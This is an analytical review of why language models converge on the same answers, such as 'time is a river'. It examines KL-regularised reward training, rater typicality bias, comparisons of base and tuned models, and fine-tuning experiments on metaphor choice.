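In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that reward training often narrows a model because the best solution to the problem is itself narrow. They call a solution multimodal if all the high-reward answers have a high probability. Under the formula, a solution can fail to be multimodal in two ways. With unequal rewards and a weak penalty, the top answer gets nearly all the probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. With equal rewards, a good answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the other good answers.

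A small simulation tested the formula for the tipping point, using one answer with a reward of 0.75 and another with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's most likely answer changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

When good answers receive unequal rewards, reward training increases the concentration and may also change which answer is most likely. When their rewards are equal, the ideal result adds no concentration among them, and any imbalance was already in the reference model. Describing both cases as collapse by design obscures this difference in where homogeneity begins.

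The formula also gives an answer zero probability only if the reference model did. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion depends on counting an answer as preserved however small its probability. Every metaphor in the last column of the table still has a nonzero probability, but a user who asked fifty times would probably get the thief metaphor every time, or every time except for one river.

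An earlier paper had applied the same formula to disagreement among raters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

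A 51–49 split among raters corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.04. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy produces the majority answer 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 88% at β = 0.02. With no penalty, it produces that answer 100% of the time. The reward model reflects the raters' preferences accurately in every case, so a more accurate one would not help.

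The reference model also distorts the result. At β = 1, the trained model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds times the reference model's odds. If the raters split 51–49 but the reference model splits 90–10, the trained model splits 90.4–9.6, so the raters have hardly any influence. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model is so one-sided that a minority preference practically disappears.

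To see how often this happens, they sampled two replies to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and computed each reply's share of the pair's combined probability. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1 in the reference models, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly.

This is weak evidence that one idea crowds out another. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of it, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Small differences in wording have the same effect. If one 100-token reply has an average log-probability only 0.05 per token higher than another's, it is about 148 (e⁵) times as probable, yet both replies could compare time to a river. The probability of "river" as an answer is a sum over thousands of such replies, and it can be moderate even if, in almost every pair of individual replies, one is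 far more probable than the other.

To correct this, they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum match the raters' proportions. But OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and a value that high indicates gibberish. Developers accept the KL penalty, even though it carries over the reference model's preferences, because it also keeps the text readable. A modified version, which applies the bonus only to text that is plausible under the reference model, avoided the problem and brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did.

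Dierking and colleagues provide some evidence that training does amplify majorities. They report that the trained side came to dominate in all their set-ups, which included RLHF runs where they flipped the preference label on 25% or 45% of the questions. In both RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty also made the models harder to steer towards the opposite view with an explicit prompt.

### Why equal rewards can still produce one answer

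In theory, when good answers earn equal rewards, training should leave the odds between them unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs produced a model that wrote only one of the two numbers. In most cases that number was 1, which the base model already favoured.

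The direction fits the theory, but the size of the effect fits only if the base model already wrote 1 almost every time it gave a valid answer. A run that settled on 2 wouldn't fit at all. Something other than the optimum seems to have contributed.

One candidate is the route that training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyses the simplest case, in which a model has one adjustable score per answer and training follows the gradient of the expected reward, without a KL penalty. Let aᵢ be the advantage of answer i, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

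d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update multiplies each answer's advantage by its current probability. If two answers are equally good, the more probable one gets the larger update, so the gap between their probabilities widens and its next update is larger still.

The equation gives a substantial effect in an invented example. Suppose a model's answers start as 30% rivers, 20% thieves and 50% failures, with a reward of 1 for either metaphor and 0 for a failure. Rivers grow from 60% of the successful answers to 83% by the time failures have dropped to 1%, and to 93% by the time failures have dropped to 0.1%. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, rivers would still make up 60% of the successful answers for any β.

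The paper goes too far in describing this collapse as inevitable and independent of regularisation. If every possible answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The drift depends on some answers failing, and it slows as failures become rare. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards the reference model, an effect the theorem leaves out. In a real model the answers share weights, so an update to one changes the others.

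Still, the paper's experiments show the predicted pattern. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, ended up putting most of the probability on one of four equally good regions of a grid, even with an entropy bonus. Dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which removes the multiplier, restored all four regions.

The path training takes matters to the question of origin because it makes the outcome depend more on the starting model than on the optimum. Among equally good answers, a small initial lead or an accident early in training decides which one reinforcement learning makes dominant.

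Another possible cause is the direction of the KL penalty. KL(π‖π_ref) puts the model in training first, which textbooks call the reverse KL. A common rule of thumb is that a model minimising a reverse KL settles on one peak of the target, while a model minimising a forward KL, with the target first, covers them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reverse direction for this reason. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that the rule holds for models too rigid to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks using either KL, so whether it learns several peaks depends on whether the target has them.

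Switching to a forward KL penalty leaves worse answers with more probability, but it helps less than the rule suggests. When two answers have equal reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer gets 71% of the probability under forward KL at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.02, compared with 73% and 99.3% under the usual penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, even under forward KL, one strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

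Language models can't represent every distribution exactly, and this may matter at low values of β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal is the base model's distribution with the invalid answers removed, but a model may not be able to represent it exactly. Suppose half of the base model's answers are invalid and the other half split 25/15/10 among river, thief and weaver. Suppose also that training can reach only two results. One keeps the three metaphors in their original proportions but still fails 2% of the time. The other fails only 0.5% of the time, but its valid answers are all "river". The varied model is closer to the base model, so a strong penalty favours it, but once β falls below about 0.02, the other model's advantage of 1.5 percentage points in validity outweighs its larger penalty. The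 paper presents this effect as a qualitative prediction. The effect is less plausible for the task of writing 1 or 2, where a language model should have no trouble representing the ideal distribution.

On open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model and counted functionally distinct answers. The starting model averaged 4.01, and models trained with two standard methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, differences well within the margin of error. An embedding-based measure fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. Their own method, which raises the reward of good answers that were rare in the reference model, averaged 4.14 or 4.62 distinct answers, depending on the direction of the penalty. Reward training therefore doesn't always reduce a model to nearly one answer, though the formula shows that it can.

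### Do raters prefer typical text?

So far the rewards have been arbitrary numbers, and the formula doesn't determine which answers earn more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to reward answers that are already likely under the base model, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people like familiar things and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

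They model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the factor exp(r/β) into exp(r_true/β) times π_ref raised to the power α/β. The result is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which enlarges every gap in the reference distribution. A weaker KL penalty also increases γ.

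With γ = 3, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9. This is recipe A from the earlier invented table. The dominant answer comes from the base model, and the raters' bias, acting through preference tuning, makes it more dominant.

A general preference for predictable text among raters is enough to strengthen the leading answer to every open question, even if the raters don't particularly like rivers and have never seen a metaphor about time. Preference tuning at two companies with different raters could therefore produce the same favourites, as long as their base models already shared them. Whether those favourites are the most frequent answers in the training text is a separate empirical question.

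### How large is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and computed each reply's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see how well the difference in log-probability predicted which reply had the higher helpfulness rating.

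The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If one reply in a pair is more typical than the other by one standard deviation, the odds that raters find it more helpful are 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, which means they choose it about 59% of the time instead of 50%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

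They also looked for the bias in four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. The base model gave the preferred reply the higher likelihood in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. This test is cruder because it does not control for quality, so the preferred replies may have been both better and more predictable. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged the replies, so that result reflects a language model's preferences, not people's.

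Differences in quality could also affect the main estimate. Two replies can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or more complete, and clear writing is often easy to predict. Raters who reward clarity would then produce a positive α even without a bias towards the familiar. The cause matters less for the effect on training, because a reward that rises with log-probability sharpens the distribution either way. But it would matter for requests like the time metaphor, where the rival answers may be equally clear and the bias measured on HelpSteer might therefore be weaker or absent.

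A larger problem is that the theory and the measurement use different quantities. The exponent γ = 1 + α/β requires the log-probability of the whole reply, while the fitted α applies to the average per token. For a reply of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent becomes

γ = 1 + α/(βn)

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, ignoring the difference gives γ = 6.7. Correcting for it gives γ = 1.057 for 100-token replies, which would turn 50/30/20 into about 51/30/19. To reach the worked example's γ of 3, β would have to be about 0.003, or the replies much shorter. At β = 0.1 and four tokens, roughly the length of "time is a river", γ is 2.4, though the estimate of α comes from ordinary chat replies and may not apply to such short ones.

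Even after the correction, the bias can have a large effect. A reply that is one standard deviation more typical than another gets about 0.35 more reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by more than 30. Replies in HelpSteer can differ that much because they differ in everything from vocabulary to structure. Two 100-token replies that differ only in whether they mention a river or a thief are much closer in average log-probability, so the bias between them is much smaller. The measured effect is therefore better evidence for a general drift towards predictable writing than for one idea displacing others that are equally well written.

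The theory also treats the base model as the reference. In ordinary RLHF, the reference is usually the model after SFT. If raters favour text that is typical of the base model while the penalty holds the new model near the SFT model, then among equally good answers the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β)

with α again applied to the whole reply. The SFT examples can then influence which answer wins. If they favoured the thief strongly enough, a taste for typical text would only partly restore the river.

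Even with the base model as the reference, sharpening acts on individual texts, not ideas. Suppose the river's 50% consists of fifty wordings with a probability of 1% each, and the thief's 30% consists of three wordings with 10% each. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling gives the thief 98% and the river 2%, because each thief wording started out ten times as likely as each river wording. Sharpening alone can therefore turn a base model that favours one idea into an assistant that favours another. The conclusion that the base model supplies the dominant answer holds only if the competing ideas are spread over their wordings in similar ways. Stock phrases like "time is a river" probably help the river by concentrating its probability in a few wordings. Testing this would require measuring the base model's probability for each wording, not only the total for each idea.

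## Do base models converge before any alignment?

The mathematics of reward training starts from a reference model that already leans towards some answers. Only experiments can show whether real base models do too, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such experiments since 2022.

### An early dispute about a number

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post about text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97. janus found much less of this in davinci, an untuned GPT-3 model, and suspected that RLHF was the cause. OpenAI had said little about how it trained text-davinci-002, and it later emerged that, instead of using RLHF, the company had fine-tuned the model on outputs that people rated highly, a form of SFT. janus added a correction, but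 many readers continued to link mode collapse to RLHF.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply written shortly before OpenAI's March 2023 GPT-4 report, repeated the test with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The reply measured the entropy of the next token at the point where the number should appear. After commenters pointed out that both tuned models descend from code-davinci-002, not davinci, the author added code-davinci-002 to the comparison.

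The RLHF model did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. On another prompt, ending in "Sure, here's the number:", the post reports that the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. That result is doubtful because text-davinci-002 seems not to have continued with a number there, and the author wrote in the comments that code-davinci-002, the base model, never had the lowest entropy by a wide margin.

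Four prompts about random numbers are limited evidence. Two of them were transcripts of a Python session and a command line, which look nothing like the conversations a tuned model learns to continue. Commenters also objected to using next-token entropy as the measure. One gave the example of a model whose stories all end in a wedding party. Each next word can still be hard to predict, so the measure would miss the collapse. The author agreed that the phenomenon is hard to measure and denied trying to refute janus's results.

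The chat-style prompts also gave the base model unusual help by ending partway through an assistant's reply, with words such as "Ok, the integer is", so the model only had to continue the answer. A base model may behave quite differently when given a plain request, and much of the later disagreement comes from whether the experimenters gave it this help.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four tuned versions, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the base model only an instruction. In the simplest task, they asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model.

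When West and Potts had models generate random numbers, all the tuned models favoured 7, and the version that Meta released gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were much more even. The tuned models' χ² statistic, which is zero when every number comes up equally often, was at least roughly ten times as high as the base models'. However, the base models were still less even than a true random generator, and their most common answer was also 7. The preference for 7 therefore existed before post-training, which added most of the concentration.

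If post-training had only sharpened the base model's distribution, as recipe A did in the invented table, a higher temperature would undo the sharpening. West and Potts tested this on the 8-billion-parameter models by raising each tuned model's temperature until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Its numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the extra probability went to text that was not a valid answer. So post-training apparently did more than sharpen the distribution, although some of the difference may arise because only the tuned models were prompted in a chat format.

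When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the totals for each number became more even, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four tuned models scored better than the base model on χ². The tuned models did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats and contain none only about once in 650 tries. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none.

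West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In rock paper scissors, the program countered the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
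| Base, 8 billion parameters | −21.6 | 33.8 |
| Tuned versions, 8 billion | −25.4 to −40.1 | −13.0 to −55.2 |
| Base, 70 billion parameters | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tuned versions, 70 billion | −21.3 to −50.1 | 6.2 to −38.0 |

The base models did better than every tuned version in both games and at both sizes, but they were still far from random. In rock paper scissors, their most likely move typically had a probability of about one half, compared with one third in random play.

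The poetry test comes closest to the open-ended requests in Infinity-Chat. People compared four-line poems on four topics, with five poems per topic from the 70-billion-parameter base model and from each of two tuned versions. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on every topic, but never the one judged most pleasant. These results depend on a single top poem per topic, so they don't measure variety, but the published examples give some idea of it. One tuned model's five poems about sleep all begin with "Softly", while the base model's five all begin differently.

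The poem ratings also suggest a reason for the difference. The raters' overall preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would favour pleasant poems over original ones. These correlations are rough because there were only four topics.

### Does tuning change a model's style?

A study of writing style seems to contradict West and Potts. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and stock phrases such as "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of several models. He divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human text and averaged the ratios, so a value of 1 means that the model uses these features as often as people do, on average. He then compared four base models with their tuned versions.

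| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment neither creates nor amplifies the distinctive style of AI text. That conclusion is too strong, because a high p-value means that chance could explain a difference, not that there is none. In three of the four pairs, the tuned average is more than twice the base average.

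The average is also a poor measure to test because one feature can dominate it. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,097 times as often as the human text did, which accounts for 87 of the 104.6 points in its average. A test of the average could therefore miss almost any change in the other features. Even a sound result would not show whether the model's answers are homogeneous, because a model could put bullet points in every reply and still give a new answer each time.

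Other work on style finds that tuning does matter. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared machine-written continuations with human texts from many genres and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range overall. Some texts from a tuned GPT-3.5 model had nearly the same values on two of the style scales. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), from the same group, reports that base models generally did better than tuned ones.

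Tuning can also weaken a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), ten essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B contained 28 pieces of Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, while ten by the tuned version contained five. This sample is tiny, but if tuning strengthens some habits and suppresses others, an average over 24 features will hide part of both effects.

### Metaphors from three base models

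Fortier, West and colleagues gave base models prompts that helped them in much the same way as the early chat-style prompts had. They asked the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For each topic and prompt, they sampled 100 replies at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

All three kinds of prompt ended with the topic and the word "is", for the model to complete. The plain prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic. The few-shot prompt first listed three familiar metaphors: life is a journey, love is a battlefield and anger is a fire. The assistant prompt added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start of the plain prompt.

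Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm with the plain prompt, but mostly to a river or a thief with the other two prompts. In all three models, the assistant prompt produced the most similar replies on average. The table shows the most common comparison under that prompt and its share of the replies.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
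| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Even without post-training, a model can be as narrow about time as an assistant is. Time is again the extreme case, with the leading vehicle averaging 83%, compared with 34% for the other four topics.

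On topics other than time, assistants do not appear much narrower than a base model that has started to answer like one. In the twelve-topic test by Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading idea averaged about 36%, excluding time. That figure and the base model's come from different topics and labels, so the comparison is rough. The test also pooled replies from 15 models, which hides preferences that differ between them, so a single assistant is probably narrower than 36% suggests.

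The contrast with the plain prompt is less certain. A program extracted the vehicles by looking for a fixed sentence pattern that replies to the plain prompt often did not follow. For nostalgia, four of the five printed examples from Olmo 3 begin with "like a", as in "like a forgotten library". Fortier and colleagues treat this messiness as a sign of diversity, but replies can vary in grammar while expressing the same idea, and extraction errors can make one idea look like several. They also note that the plain prompt produced some convergence on time. The assistant prompt may therefore have added less concentration than the published distributions suggest.

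### The effect of the example metaphors

The examples in the few-shot prompt are themselves clichés, which is a more basic problem. Fortier and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the examples and asking for time metaphors again.

| Vehicles in the three examples | River | Thief | Anything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollercoaster, drug, storm (common) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Journey, garden, microwave (mixed) | 64% | 15% | 21% |
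| Library, garden, kettle (less conventional) | 27% | 2% | 71% |

None of the example vehicles became especially common in the replies, so the model was not simply copying. The river remained the most common vehicle with all three sets of examples, but the replies were less concentrated when the examples were less conventional. In that case, 71% of the replies used something other than a river or a thief, with 26 different vehicles among them.

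In another test, the examples compared life to a tide, love to a storm and anger to a drought. This time the answers themselves changed, and images such as mist, a seed, fog and a garden appeared across the topics.

An ideal text predictor would behave in much the same way. Suppose the training data contain conventional metaphor lists, which compare time to a river in 85% of cases, and inventive lists, which do so in 15%. The examples in a prompt are evidence about which kind of list the model is continuing. If the model gives the conventional kind a probability of 96%, it will answer "river" 82% of the time. If that probability is 70%, the rate falls to 64%, and if it is 17%, the rate falls to 27%. These rates match the table, and the model can produce them without being any narrower than the two kinds of writing it learned from.

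On this reading, the convergence is latent only in the sense that the model has learned some conventional metaphors and uses them when the context calls for them. This is compatible with the pretraining account, as with the ideal base model described earlier, but it does not explain why assistants write conventionally. Changing the examples can lower a base model's river share from 82% to 27%, so the base model does not determine the concentration by itself. Post-training influences it by settling which kind of writing an assistant produces.

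### Opening words taken from an assistant

The assistant prompt avoids the problem with the examples, since "Sure! Happy to help." contains no metaphors. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, studied the effect of such openings in more detail. They measured the branching factor,

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole reply and N is its length in tokens. B is the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step.

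Across the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their tuned versions. The gap could be much larger at the start of a reply, with a branching factor of about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 equally likely openings and the tuned model about 2.5. Tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

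Some of the base models' extra breadth consists of mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on multiple-choice science questions. When they changed from fairly restricted sampling (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9) to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1, the base model's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

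These results favour the alignment account of concentration, but Yang and colleagues propose a mechanism that favours the pretraining account. They suggest that tuning mainly teaches a model to open with words like "Sure", and that the base model's distribution is already narrow after such words.

In one test, a 70-billion-parameter base model wrote replies, and a small tuned model with 8 billion parameters supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no token a high probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the reply. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

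The result is consistent with the proposal, but also with other explanations. The small tuned model's words were substituted exactly where the base model was uncertain, so the procedure removed the points at which replies would have diverged. Some drop in diversity would be likely even if the substituted words had nothing to do with an assistant's style. The small model could also supply content. If the base model was uncertain after "Time is a", the tuned model might supply "river". A comparison in which another base model supplied the words would help separate these effects. Fortier and colleagues' assistant prompt is better evidence on this point, because every word after the fixed opening comes from the base model.

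The branching factor also counts tokens rather than ideas. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues in almost the same way after either. The branching factor at that step is 2, although the two outputs mean almost the same thing.

One study found that base models narrow as a reply gets longer. Replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of a reply with random ones made the branching factor jump, after which it generally fell again, in both base and tuned models. But this narrowing happens within a single reply, and one reply could settle on rivers and the next on thieves, so it doesn't show that a base model tends to give the same answer each time.

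### Thieves before tuning, rivers after

If alignment revealed an answer that the base model already favoured, the base and aligned models should favour the same one. They do for time metaphors in Llama, but apparently not in Olmo 3. Under the assistant prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model chose a thief 85% of the time, which leaves at most 15% for the river. Fortier and colleagues also print one time metaphor from each of the same model's three post-training stages, and all three are rivers. If the tuned versions had kept the base model's preferences, the chance of getting three rivers would be less than 0.4%.

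The requests were worded differently and three replies are very few, but the 32-billion-parameter versions gave the river three more times. Other topics show similar changes. After light fine-tuning, Llama's most common answer was still a river for time and a shadow for doubt, but it changed to a photograph for nostalgia, a map for language and a compass for hope.

Fortier and colleagues' explanation, that a base model has several competing favourites, fits these cases, since the river was probably among Olmo 3's options, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. A base model has learned every stock metaphor for time, and with enough prompts researchers could probably get it to rank almost any of them first. To say that alignment revealed the river, one would want a prompt, chosen without looking at the tuned model's answers, for which the base model ranks the river first. Parikh's one-word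 categories come closer to this test. The base models ranked the overall favourite first more often than not, though in many categories they ranked something else first.

The Olmo 3 result is more like recipe B than recipe A. The base model's answers were already very concentrated when it responded as an assistant, and post-training seems to have changed which answer came first. Latent convergence can therefore explain why this model gives such a narrow range of answers about time, but not why the river comes first in its tuned versions.

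### Chatbot text in the training data

Base models may also have learned how an assistant answers from their training data. Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 all appeared after ChatGPT, when the web already contained a great deal of chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as the last model in its comparison whose training data contained no text from earlier language models. Developers also add assistant-like text on purpose, as the Olmo team did in mid-training. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that it may have been trained on more instruction-like data, though they didn't examine its training data.

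A small amount of chatbot-written text in the pretraining data could have a large effect on how a base model continues the assistant prompt. Suppose one document in a thousand is a chatbot reply, and chatbot replies are a thousand times as likely as other documents to contain "Sure! Happy to help." Once that phrase appears, the odds that the model is continuing a chatbot reply are about even. Its continuation would then draw heavily on text written by other companies' tuned models. The new model would have learned its convergence in pretraining, but the convergence might have begun in an older model's post-training.

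Yang and colleagues checked for a different kind of data contamination by testing whether models had lower branching factors on prompts that resembled their training data. Some tuned Llama 3 models did, but the difference was too small to explain the whole effect of alignment. The test did not measure how much chatbot text was in the base models' training data.

Two findings count against the simplest version of the contamination explanation. The base version of Llama 3.1 had the best stylistic range in the benchmark even though it is much newer than davinci-002, so any chatbot text in its training data did not make its writing uniform. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 preferred the thief as a metaphor for time. If they had copied their time metaphors from chatbots, they should have preferred the river, which appeared in about 90% of the assistant replies that Jiang and colleagues shared. They may still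 have learned from chatbots to follow a cheerful opening with a short, familiar phrase, and taken the phrase itself from human writing.

A base model older than ChatGPT would give a cleaner test, because it cannot have been trained on ChatGPT's output. One such model is code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 series from which ChatGPT was developed. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that code-davinci-002 has low entropy after "Sure, here's the number:". If the measurement were more reliable, this would be a sign of latent convergence without training on chatbot text. The test is hard to repeat because OpenAI began to withdraw public access to the model soon after the post appeared.

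## Can fine-tuning create a convergence the base model lacked?

A base model can settle on a river or a thief before any post-training if the prompt makes it answer like an assistant. This leaves open whether fine-tuning only brings out answers the base model already favours or can also make it converge on an answer it would otherwise never give. Fortier and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a base model on data they controlled, and concluded that fine-tuning can amplify a convergence but not introduce one. Other experiments, and one of their own results, suggest that it can also introduce one.

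### Teaching the format without the answers

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small dataset of instructions and answers that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 requests for metaphors, with answers that Claude wrote in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of these 30 examples was about the topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope), and none used a vehicle that might influence the model's metaphors for those topics, such as a river. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They kept the model from the 14th pass through the data and sampled 100 metaphors from it for each test topic.

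The tuned model favoured one vehicle for most topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers about hope were more varied. When the 30 examples used the less common form "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", the model used similar vehicles but concentrated on them less. Other temperature and top-p settings changed the most common vehicle in only one of 15 cases.

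Since the fine-tuning data contained none of these vehicles, the model must have learned them in pretraining. But the base model may not have preferred them, because under the assistant prompt it had favoured other vehicles for nostalgia, language and hope. The 30 examples therefore changed the favourite for three of the five topics. The model may have learned from them a literary style in which photographs and maps are the stock images. Fortier and colleagues also report a preliminary finding that an answer's frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict convergence, so it remains unclear what in pretraining produces these favourites.

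### Adding one metaphor per topic

They then added one metaphor for each of the five topics to the same data and trained again. The instruction was identical to the test prompt, so the model saw the exact test question with the same answer 14 times, once in each pass over the data. In separate runs, the added metaphor used the vehicle that was most frequent after the first experiment, the second most frequent, the sixth most frequent, or a food the model had never mentioned. The food metaphors compared time to a sandwich, nostalgia to a cupcake and doubt to a piece of sushi left out too long.

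When the added metaphor used the favourite vehicle, that vehicle appeared in 48–92% of the answers, depending on the topic. The sixth most frequent vehicle appeared in only 1–12% when it was the one added, and the model adopted none of the foods. The low figure for the sixth vehicle is surprising because some of these vehicles are quite ordinary. For time, the sixth vehicle was the thief, which the Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models use more often than the river.

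To check that LoRA was not responsible, Fortier and colleagues repeated the main conditions with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The table shows how often the favourite vehicle appeared.

| Topic and favourite | Format examples only | Plus one example of the favourite | Plus one food example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
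| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Again, the injected foods never appeared. But the food examples reduced the favourite's share for every topic, from an average of 43% to 26% (last column), an effect that the conclusion leaves out. With LoRA, the leading vehicle's average share fell from 39% to 32%. Apparently, an example that the model never imitated could still make its answers less concentrated. Some of the smaller drops may be noise, since a share based on 100 samples has a standard error of up to 5 points and separate training runs also differ. The drop from 79% to 32% for nostalgia is too large to be sampling error.

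Fortier and colleagues infer that more varied instruction data might not directly reduce homogeneity. Their results mostly support this for the dominant answer, which changed only for hope in the LoRA runs, from a compass to a window. But concentration fell, which does not clearly support their inference.

### How many copies does a new answer need?

For time, they also varied the number of copies of the added metaphor. One copy was enough for the model to adopt the river metaphor. One copy of the sandwich metaphor was not enough, but five to seven were. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce an answer that the model would not otherwise give, and the finding that it cannot applies only when there are few copies. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one copy is a strong intervention, because models converge on many answers that do not appear in their alignment data.

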